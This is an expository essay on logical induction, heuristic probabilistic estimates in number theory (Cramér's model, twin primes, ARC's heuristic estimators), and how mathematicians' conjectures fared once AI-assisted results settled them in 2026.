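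A trader cannot profit from these swings, because it has to trade before it knows which way the next one will go, but it can profit from a permanent bias. Suppose that however late we stop counting, the prices so far have been too low by at least 5 cents on average. Starting on day 1,001, a trader buys 1/100,000 of a share of each of the next 100,000 sentences, or one share in all. The first 101,000 sentences were too cheap by at least $5,050 in total, and the first 1,000 account for at most $1,000 of this. The trader therefore gains at least $4,050/100,000, or about 4 cents, once all the answers have arrived. It can then start again with a smaller fraction of a share of each sentence, so it exploits the prices even if the answers take a very long time.

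The bias must settle at 0 for any efficient rule that spaces out its choices enough for a program to work out the answer to each chosen sentence before the rule chooses the next. For example, a rule could pick one sentence from a group, then skip any groups that come up while the program calculates the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of the pseudorandomness theorem in which the sentences need to look random only to rules that wait in this way. If the digits are unpredictable, this version implies that a logical inductor's prices for the grouped sentences approach 50 cents. Someone who judged the reasoner by its record on the whole list could easily conclude that these prices were bad.

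### Sentences that PA leaves open

Goodstein's theorem is true, but PA neither proves nor refutes it. Its price in a logical inductor for PA must converge to a value strictly between $0 and $1, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. If the price converged to $0, a trader could exploit it by buying shares at 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on. If it converged to $1, a similar trader could exploit it by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a minimum distance between the limit and either $0 or $1, which is larger for sentences that a shorter program can write out, but their theorems don't determine the limit itself.

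For each n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0. A program can quickly write down these claims, so the reasoner's credence in the nth claim on day n approaches 1. Its credence that all the sequences reach 0 never approaches 1, so its credences violate the Gaifman condition. Any coherent credences that a program can approach must violate this condition.

Similarly, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches $1. The price of the general claim that PA is consistent stays below $1 forever. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the first result is unimpressive on its own, since a program could achieve it by treating every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction. But such a program would treat inconsistent theories as consistent for a long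 time. If a program efficiently lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to give the nth theory a high probability of being inconsistent by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long.

Non-dogmatism also lets a reasoner add axioms later. To accept Goodstein's theorem as an axiom, the reasoner can divide the price of "A and Goodstein's theorem" by the price of Goodstein's theorem, for every sentence A. These conditional prices, capped at $1, form a logical inductor for the larger theory. If the price of Goodstein's theorem approached 0, the division could give unreasonable results.

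All these guarantees concern agreement with proof, which can differ from truth. For a digit of pi there is no difference, because a finite calculation determines the digit and PA can reproduce that calculation. But suppose the deductive process supplied the theorems of PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is this theory, and a logical inductor for it would have all the properties described here while approaching certainty that PA is inconsistent. Logical induction takes the axioms as given, so it cannot explain how mathematicians came to accept true ones.

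### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor can also have credences about its own prices. On day n, it has a price for the nth sentence on an efficient list and an expectation of what that sentence's price will be on a chosen later day. The gap between these two numbers shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, the inductor doesn't keep pricing such sentences at 60 cents while expecting to price them at 80 cents the next day.

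Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result they call self-trust. In the long run, the reasoner assigns a sentence a probability of at least about 95%, given that its price will be above 95 cents on a certain later day. This holds even for sentences with low prices today. Roughly, the reasoner assumes that if it later becomes confident, it will have good grounds.

Sentences about the later prices themselves have to be an exception. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day 1,000 is below 50 cents. If that price will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so a reasoner told this in advance would be wrong to trust the price and answer 50%. The theorem avoids this problem by using a gradual threshold. In the long run, a logical inductor gives the sentence a very low probability if we tell it that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, but about 50% if we tell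 it only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

Self-trust is a belief about reliability, and it is no evidence that the prices on a particular day are any good.

### One conjecture on one day

These results are most informative about how credences relate to frequencies, at least for lists that a program can write out efficiently. They also support the method's long-run reliability on such lists, but they establish almost nothing about the reliability of any one belief.

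Suppose the shortest proof of some conjecture in PA has a billion characters, so that in the standard example the deductive process supplies the conjecture on day one billion. We can change any logical inductor's price for the conjecture to 1 cent on every day before then, and the result is still a logical inductor. A trader can make only a limited amount from a finite number of days, so the change cannot turn a limited gain into an unlimited one. Traders may also base later trades on the altered prices, but this gives them no new power, because we could have written those prices into their programs from the start. For the same reason, a logical inductor may price a false conjecture at 99 cents until the day it is refuted.

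Early prices can even be inconsistent with one another. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that on day 17, a logical inductor might price a sentence at 1 cent and the conjunction of that sentence with another at 12 cents. Dividing the second price by the first would give a conditional probability of 1,200%, so they cap conditional probabilities at 100%.

*Logical Induction* defends its focus on lists by noting that a single sentence belongs to many of them. Take the claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32. One list contains the claim that the program outputs 17 on input n, for every n, and another contains the claim that it outputs m on input 32, for every m. If the reasoner has learned the patterns in these lists, it should have a sensible credence in the claim they share. This is a good reason to expect reasonable credences in individual sentences, but it doesn't guarantee them, because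 the reasoner may reach input 32 long before it learns any of the patterns.

*Math for AI safety* suggests using logical induction to estimate how likely an opponent's program is to cooperate, and describes it as a precise way for a bounded agent to update its confidence while proofs are still being discovered. That description is accurate, but none of the theorems guarantees that the estimate will be good by the time an agent facing a single opponent has to act.

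Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is no general rule for calculating how long the reasoner needs. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and name a day such that, if PA proves the sentence, the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 from then on. We could then find out whether PA proves any given sentence by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other tries smaller and smaller margins and looks for a price outside the margin on or after the named day. If PA proves the sentence, only the first search succeeds. If PA does not prove it, the limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds for some small margin. But no machine can determine for every sentence whether PA proves it, so the program cannot exist.

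This result does not rule out useful limits for particular kinds of sentence. For the algorithm in "Logical Induction", the limit on each trader's gains also limits how many profitable mistakes the trader can find, but not how long it takes to find them. An observer generally cannot tell when a logical inductor's price for a sentence is close to its final value. Provability induction partly makes up for this by giving the reasoner good credences in sentences it is still far from proving, but the theorem sets no time by which this must begin.

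### Calibration and safety compared

Under Williamson's repaired safety condition, a belief is safe only if the same method could not easily have produced a false belief about some other statement. Whether a credence is well calibrated, in the calibration theorem's sense, also depends on how other statements turn out. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss safety, so this comparison is an inference from the two definitions.

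Suppose we count a logical inductor as believing a sentence when it assigns that sentence a probability above 95%. On any efficiently computable list of sentences that PA can prove or disprove, if the proportion of its beliefs that are true converges, the limit is at least 95%. This is a low error rate across a family of similar questions, which is much of what Williamson's repair seems to require of a good method.

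Logical induction may even do better with the generality problem, the difficulty of deciding how broadly to describe a method. The verdict on the tester who always used base 2 depended on whether we counted all odd numbers or only those of the form 2ᵖ − 1. We do not have to choose with a logical inductor, because a program can easily pick the numbers of that form out of a longer list and check them promptly. The theorem on bias therefore covers them separately and rules out permanent overconfidence about them, however good the inductor's record on other numbers. This works only for infinite families that an efficient rule can pick out, and a logical inductor may learn about some of them much later than others.

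The two conditions differ more in how they treat possible worlds. Safety depends on what the believer could easily have believed, while the calibration theorem concerns the actual truth values and prices of the sentences on one list. A logical induction algorithm without random choices gives a sentence the same price on a given day every time it runs correctly. If it believes a true sentence of arithmetic for no good reason, it could not easily have believed otherwise, so the belief is as trivially safe as the ones a school might have taught for generations. The calibration theorem doesn't rule out that bad belief either, because a single sentence has no effect on a long-run frequency.

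A low error rate may also not be enough for safety. Williamson denies that being safe is the same as running a small risk, and a logical inductor may forever be wrong about one in 25 of the sentences it prices at 96 cents. Safety is also a condition on beliefs, so it doesn't apply to most of what a logical inductor does well. A price of 10 cents for the claim that a remote digit is a 7 may be exactly right, but it isn't a belief that the digit is a 7, and it is hardly a confident belief that the digit is not a 7.

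The theorems do not guarantee any version of sensitivity. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a logical inductor's conditional prices might have been sensible estimates of what would follow if it were false. Garrabrant and colleagues think there are intuitive reasons to expect this, but they cannot guarantee it because the price of the theorem's negation approaches 0.

### Track records and reasons

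Another criticism concerns where the credences come from. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical induction with estimates based on arguments about the quantity being estimated. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, so it reasons inductively even about mathematics. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* similarly concedes that how its algorithm updates credences is not very transparent, and leaves room for a more principled account of how a single inference should change them.

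This matters most for single conjectures. A mathematician who is 90% sure of a conjecture can often give a reason specific to it, such as a rough calculation of how many counterexamples to expect. In a logical inductor, the same calculation could influence the price only through a trader that used it, and the trader would have lasting influence only if such calculations had been profitable before. A good argument of a new kind would have no track record, so the theorems don't require the price to respond to it as soon as someone finds it.

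## Heuristic estimates: reasoning without proof

Mathematicians often estimate how many counterexamples a conjecture should have by treating something fixed as if it were random. The best-known example is the model of the primes that Harald Cramér introduced in 1936. We go through the whole numbers from 3 upwards and put each number n into a set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. The primes are not random, but if nearly every set built this way has some property, we have a reason to expect the primes to have it too. For instance, such a set has on average about 78,626 members up to one million, and there are 78,498 primes in that range. *Small gaps between prime numbers*, a survey, uses the model to predict that gaps between consecutive primes exceed three times the average about one time in 20.

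Such arguments often take only a few lines, even for questions nobody can settle by proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing probabilistic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures, and that Cramér's model was enough for about 30%. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because nobody has a precise test for whether such an argument is sound.

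### Counting twin primes

Suppose we want to know how many pairs of primes x and x + 2 lie below one million. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/ln² N, and there would be about N/ln² N pairs. For N = 1,000,000, this estimate is 5,239, but the actual count is 8,169.

Part of the error comes from treating every number as if it were near one million. Smaller numbers are more likely to be prime, and adding up 1/ln² n for each n gives about 6,250. The rest comes from divisibility by small primes, which links x to x + 2. Two independent numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so we should double the estimate. The probability that neither number is divisible by 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for two independent numbers, but only 1/3 for x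 and x + 2, because x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. We should therefore multiply by 3/4. For any larger prime p, the same reasoning gives a factor of p(p − 2)/(p − 1)², which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7.

The product of all these factors is about 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 8,250, within 1% of the actual count. Hardy and John Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that no further correction matters as N grows.

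The expected number of pairs grows without limit, so the model gives probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. However, *Primes in short intervals* (2020) points out that Cramér's original model also gives probability 1 to the claim that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only how far the count might stray by chance, and leave out the risk that someone will notice a connection that changes the whole estimate.

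This helps answer how much Yitang Zhang's theorem on prime gaps should have raised credence in the twin prime conjecture. The theorem did not change the estimated number of twin primes, so it could raise credence only by making an undiscovered obstacle less likely. In August 2026, *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) proved that gaps of at most 240 occur infinitely often, improving the previous bound of 246. The next month Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, announced a bound of 186, reached with the help of AI. Su says in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) that a proof of the conjecture is still far off, because the method faces a structural barrier before it reaches 2.

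### Primes in short intervals

Cramér's model ignores small divisors, so it allows even numbers above 2 to be prime. This does little harm over long intervals. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the model correctly predicts the number of primes between X and X + X^(1/2 + ε), for any fixed ε above 0. Near 10^100, such intervals contain somewhat more than 10^50 numbers.

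The model fails in much shorter intervals. Near 10^100, ln x is about 230 and its cube is about 12 million, so the model predicts about 53,000 primes in an interval of that length. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the percentage error in such predictions does not shrink to zero as x grows, contrary to the model. If the length is any fixed power of ln x above 2, there are arbitrarily large x where the interval contains at least a fixed percentage more primes than predicted, and others where it contains at least a fixed percentage fewer.

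For example, 210 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so adding any number from 2 to 10 to a positive multiple of 210 gives a number divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. None of these nine numbers is prime, although on average about two numbers in nine are not divisible by any of the four. Maier used products of many more primes, for which the effect persists over longer intervals and can produce a surplus of primes as well as a shortage.

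The repair is to remove the multiples of small primes first and then choose at random among the remaining numbers. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019) describes two models of this type that reproduce Maier's result. The deviations Maier constructed are extremely small, according to *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026), so the original model remains accurate for most purposes. But nobody could have predicted its failure over short intervals from its accuracy over long ones.

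### Patterns that hold for a very long time

The usual estimate for the number of primes up to x is li(x), the area under the curve 1/ln t, which nearly equals the sum of Cramér's probabilities. At one million, it is about 130 too high. It was too high at every value anyone had checked by 1914, when Littlewood proved that the number of primes overtakes it infinitely often. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, reports that the first crossing comes no later than about 1.4 × 10^316. Calculations up to 10^19 have found no crossing.

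Mathematicians understand why the pattern lasts so long. In effect, li(x) counts the square of each prime as half a prime, so it is too high by roughly half the number of primes up to √x, which is 84 when x is one million. The remaining error fluctuates, and it can overcome this excess only because its largest swings grow very slightly faster, by a factor proportional to ln ln ln x. The value of ln ln ln x is about 1.3 when x is 10^19 and only 1.9 when x is 10^316.

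The Mertens conjecture is a similar case. We give each positive integer a score of 0 if the square of a prime divides it. Otherwise, the score is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. In 1897, Franz Mertens conjectured that the sum of the first n scores lies between −√n and √n for every n above 1, having checked this up to 10,000. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985, but their proof did not produce a specific counterexample. Later calculations found none up to 10^16.

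Here a heuristic argument gave the right answer when the numerical evidence did not. About 61% of numbers have a score other than 0. If a fair coin toss decided each of those scores, their total would typically be about 0.78√n in size and would lie outside Mertens's limits about 20% of the time. If the tosses went on forever, the total would cross the limits infinitely often. The coin model was right that there would be a counterexample, but it was badly wrong about how soon one should appear, because the real totals stray much less than the model predicts.

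### A program that weighs arguments

Number theorists rely on experience to decide when a random model applies. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to turn this judgement into a program. ARC tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks in order to make AI systems safe. The researchers' basic rule is the presumption of independence. If we have estimated the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply the two estimates to get the probability that both are true. We revise the answer if we later notice a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated much the same rule in 2012.

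The rule can give a definite credence in a single statement, such as the claim that some 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros. SHA-256 is a widely used scrambling function with a 256-bit output. If the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

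Independence can also fail in ways that are easy to overlook. A number near one million is prime if none of the 168 primes up to 1,000 divides it. If we treat divisibility by each of these primes as independent and multiply the chances that each one doesn't divide the number, we estimate that about 8.1% of such numbers are prime. The actual figure is about 7.2%. A number of that size cannot have many large prime factors, so having one makes others less likely.

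Christiano and colleagues want a program they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and any set of arguments about that quantity, and always returns a number, which is a default estimate if there are no arguments. A proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement if the proof is invalid. The estimator has to consider all the arguments together, because a new one may undermine an old one.

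They illustrate this with a circuit that has three random input bits and outputs 1 with probability 2/8. We can build such a circuit from gates A, B and C. Gate A outputs 1 if the first or second bit is 1, gate B outputs 1 if the second or third bit is 1, and gate C outputs 1 if the first and third bits differ. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of the statements "A and C are both 1" and "B and C are both 1" is true.

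A and B are each 1 with probability 3/4, and C is 1 with probability 1/2. If we treat everything as independent, each statement is true with probability 3/8, and exactly one is true with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64. Three further observations then change the estimate:

| Observation | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Both statements involve C, so the output is 1 only if C is 1 and A and B differ | 1/2 × 3/8 = 18.75% |
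| A and B both use the second bit, so they differ with probability 1/4, not 3/8 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5% |
| Whenever A and B differ, C is 1 | 1/4 = 25% |

The last estimate is exact. The second observation is correct, but it moves the estimate away from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good, so someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead it.

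They list six properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. One is that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. This rules out estimating a quantity by the midpoint of its best provable upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The midpoint method gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2, whereas the presumption of independence gives each 1/4. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

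### Do coincidences have reasons?

A heuristic estimate is reliable only if some argument would correct it when it is badly wrong. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposes that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of pi's digits were 3s, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, posted in 2025, states a version of this idea as a precise conjecture.

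The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs. Each has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 1/2ⁿ, so we would expect about 2ⁿ of these outputs to end in n zeros. The probability that none does is about 1/e^(2ⁿ). For n = 10, we would expect 1,024, and the probability of none is less than 1 in 10^444. Still, some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

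ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, with two properties:

1. For every circuit in which the coincidence occurs, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

If V also had to reject every circuit without the coincidence, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The conjecture requires less, so V can wrongly accept some circuits, as a person might accept a good heuristic argument for a false claim. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a post from March 2025, proves that under an extra assumption, even a weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. It does not prove any of these forms.

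If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this coincidence has a short piece of evidence for it that a program can check. The conjecture doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the evidence in a reasonable time, or that the evidence would describe the circuit's structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that nobody can prove the conjecture from the usual axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. If the conjecture is false, some mathematical coincidences may have no short explanation, and ARC might give up its belief that neural networks can be explained. However, the conjecture could also be false because of a flaw in how ARC formulated it.

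### Results and setbacks in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal. The usual way to estimate a program's average output is to run it on random inputs. According to the "matching sampling principle" in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an estimator that reasons from the program's structure can do at least as well in the same time, if it has a suitable explanation of that structure. For example, suppose a failure occurs only if three independent events all happen, each with probability one in a million. The failure has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about three million runs.

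The main success so far is a method for estimating the average output of a neural network with random weights without running any inputs through it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, approximate averages, correlations and measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth and estimates above a certain accuracy, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of units in each layer. The proof covers only some types of network. In experiments on another common type, with four hidden layers of 256 units, their methods beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

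Random weights are a favourable case, because training has not yet created connections that an independence assumption would miss. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which it must identify such structure and use it to correct an estimate. It also acknowledges that ARC still has no clear definition of the kind of reasoning the estimators should use.

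Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks failure may become clear within 6 to 12 months.

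### Does checking cases support a general claim?

ARC's estimators may examine particular cases, but they may not assume that other cases are similar. In an example from the same overview, each number below 2³⁰ is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, and −1 if it has an odd number. If we check 1,000 of these numbers at random and their scores add up to 40, sampling gives an estimated average of 40/1,000. An ARC estimator that treats the scores as unrelated returns 40/2³⁰, which is almost 0, because it estimates a score of 0 for every number we haven't checked.

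Some philosophers have taken a similar attitude to evidence in arithmetic. Frege wrote in 1884 that one place in space is as good as another for testing a physical law, whereas a number's position in the series affects its properties. In 2007 Alan Baker argued that checking cases gives no support to a claim about all numbers, because we can check only comparatively small numbers and so our sample is always biased.

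George Pólya's conjecture illustrates the danger. In 1919 he checked every n from 2 to 1,500 and found that at least half of the numbers from 1 to n had an odd number of prime factors, again counting repeats. (The number 1 has no prime factors, so it counts as even.) He conjectured that this was true for every n above 1. The conjecture first fails when n is 906,150,257.

Critics of Baker, including Walsh and Waxman, reply that physical samples are biased too, because everything we observe is fairly near us in space and time. Baker answers that we already know that size affects how numbers behave, but have no such reason to think that nearness to us affects how physical objects behave. Paseau does not find the critics' objection decisive, but argues that scepticism about small cases matters less in practice than it seems, because mathematicians usually know something about a conjecture besides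 the small cases checked.

His main example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2021 computers had confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Under the presumption of independence, an even number m should be the sum of two primes in about m/(2 ln² m) ways. This is about 10 ways when m is 1,000, about 2,600 when m is one million, and about 10¹⁵ when m is 4 × 10¹⁸. Counterexamples are therefore most likely among small numbers, so checking those is a better test of the conjecture than checking equally many larger ones.

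Baker has since changed his mind, and argued in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024) that the bias towards small numbers makes the evidence stronger. If 1,000 professional athletes all fall within a supposed limit on human strength, this supports the limit better than a test of 1,000 ordinary people would. Baker thinks the numbers up to 1,000 are like the athletes because they include so many unusual cases, where a false general claim is likely to fail. For instance, 2 is the only even prime, and 144 is the only square Fibonacci number above 1.

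This argument is a good one for claims that can be checked separately for each number, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It seems much weaker for the Pólya and Mertens conjectures, which concern running totals. An unusual number changes a running total no more than any other number does, and the first thousand totals would look the same whether the pattern lasted forever or broke down at 10^20.

Suppose someone gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true, a 10% chance of first failing within the range she is about to check, and a 40% chance of first failing later. If she finds no failure, her credence in the conjecture rises to 50/90, or about 56%. So checking did support it, contrary to Baker's earlier view. But the odds that it is true rather than false at some later point are still 5 to 4, because she would have found no failure in either case. Those odds depend on her starting credences,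 and a heuristic argument can give her a reason for them. For Goldbach's conjecture, the heuristic argument makes a first failure beyond 4 × 10¹⁸ extremely unlikely. For the Mertens conjecture, the coin model made an eventual failure almost certain, however many cases Mertens checked.

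## How well mathematicians' unproved beliefs have held up

Mertens's conjecture stood for 88 years before anyone refuted it. Old conjectures used to be settled one at a time, but in 2026 AI systems helped settle so many that we can compare a large set of expectations with the answers. The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). It is hard to find out what people expected beforehand, because once they know an answer they can easily feel they had expected it all along.

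### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2. If it is true, it limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from the estimate li(x). For x near 10^100, the difference would be at most about 10^50, ignoring smaller factors.

Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis, but a few recorded their doubts. Littlewood, who had proved that the number of primes up to x sometimes exceeds li(x), wrote in 1962 that he thought the hypothesis was false and that there was no evidence for it. In the 1970s Don Zagier, then a sceptic, bet Enrico Bombieri two bottles of wine against it. He gave Bombieri the wine after computers had shown that the first 300 million zeros lie on the critical line.

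On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians had already believed, found with the company's AI, Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, have verified it. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, so it confirms that Miller's primality test never errs.

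Experts were much worse at predicting how a proof would come about. OpenAI's October release included a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros with a real part above 7/8. It reduces the possible error near 10^100 only to about 10^87.5. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of it as "complete science fiction". In these remarks, both express surprise that someone could prove the weaker result, and neither expresses doubt that it was true.

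### Unit distances and fast multiplication

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. With spacing 1/5, each such point has 12 others at distance 1, eight of them because 3² + 4² = 5², which makes about 6n pairs. Spacing 1/65 gives about 18n. Erdős showed that well-chosen grids make the number of pairs per point grow without limit, though extremely slowly, and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

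There was some evidence for the conjecture. In 2011 Jiří Matoušek proved that a similar limit holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. But on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample, using ideas from algebraic number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. The article appeared after the refutation, so it is weaker evidence of earlier opinion than a poll taken beforehand would have been. Matoušek's theorem turned out to be a poor guide to ordinary distance, which is one of the exceptions it allows.

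Around 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in substantially fewer than the n² steps of the school method. A student, Anatoly Karatsuba, heard him say so and within about a week found a method that takes roughly n^1.58 steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that takes close to n log n steps and conjectured that n log n was the limit. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that reaches n log n. The same year, other researchers showed that if a certain conjecture about sending data through networks is true, circuits for multiplication cannot be smaller than n log n.

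In October 2026 OpenAI released algorithms that beat n log n, both for multiplying integers and for the Fourier transform, a calculation that fast multiplication depends on. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the Fourier transform's running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999. If we take that exponent literally and ignore constant factors, the new algorithm saves about one step in three trillion on an input of a billion numbers, which is too small a difference for anyone to have noticed by timing programs.

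Kolmogorov's conjecture and its successor both said that no faster method exists, and the main support for each was that capable people had looked for one and failed. Failed searches are weak evidence when the method could be any possible program. The 2019 theorem added less support than it seemed to, because it relied on an unproved conjecture about networks. If someone can lay out the new multiplication algorithm as an equally small circuit, that conjecture is false too.

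### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which in three dimensions send each point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The absolute value of a map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its partial derivatives, is the factor by which the map changes volume near each point. Where the determinant is not 0, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map sends any two points to different places, however far apart, and another polynomial map reverses it.

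Alpöge announced a counterexample on 19 July 2026, which Claude had found after a friend of his, Akhil Mathew, asked whether there might be one. If we write u for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

- P = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

We can check by hand that two points have the same image. At (1, 0, 2), xy is 0 and u is 1, so P = 2, Q = 3 × 2 = 6 and R = 2 − 2 = 0. At (0, 6, −142), u is again 1, so P = −142 + 36 × 4 = 2, Q = 6 and R = 0. Both points go to (2, 6, 0), so the map has no inverse.

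It remains to check the determinant. Suppose that x is not 0, and write a for 1/x and t for y + 1/x. If we solve the third equation for z and substitute the result into the other two, nearly everything cancels:

- P = t² + at − Rt³
- Q = 2a + 4t − 3Rt²

When we change variables in stages, the determinants of the stages multiply. We can therefore go from (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R) in three stages:

1. Replace z with R and keep x and y. The determinant is the rate at which R changes with z, which is −x³.
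2. Replace x and y with a and t. The determinant is −1/x².
3. Replace a and t with P and Q, and keep R. The determinant is t(4 − 6Rt) − 2(2t + a − 3Rt²), which simplifies to −2a, or −2/x.

The product of −x³, −1/x² and −2/x is −2, so the determinant is −2 wherever x is not 0. The determinant is a polynomial and therefore continuous, so it is also −2 where x is 0.

The same substitution explains why different points can have the same image. Eliminating a from the equations for P and Q leaves a cubic equation in t, Rt³ − 2t² + Qt − 2P = 0, so a typical target has three solutions, each from a different starting point. For (2, 6, 0) the cubic term vanishes and the solutions are t = 1 and t = 2. The first gives (1, 0, 2) again, and the second gives a third point with the same image, (−1, 3, 11). The point (0, 6, −142), where x is 0 and t is undefined, takes the place of the missing solution.

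A rough count of equations would have suggested that no such map exists, but it was never good evidence against a counterexample. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the determinant of a map of degree 7 could have degree as high as 18. In that case 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, while three general polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust. But the count treats the conditions as unrelated, and mathematicians already knew many invertible maps that met all of them.

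Once the answer was known, people found easier ways to reach it. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, constructs essentially the same map with elementary algebra. No coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two simpler polynomials, so it is enough to find a map with a constant determinant and a coordinate that factorises. R, for example, is the product of x and 2 − 3xy − x²z. The simplest candidate for such a coordinate is x + x²y. A 1955 theorem of Arne Magnus rules it out in two dimensions, because its degree, 3, is prime. Van den Essen at first assumed that making it work in three dimensions was "too much to hope for", but then found that he could do so with a small change to his finished example.

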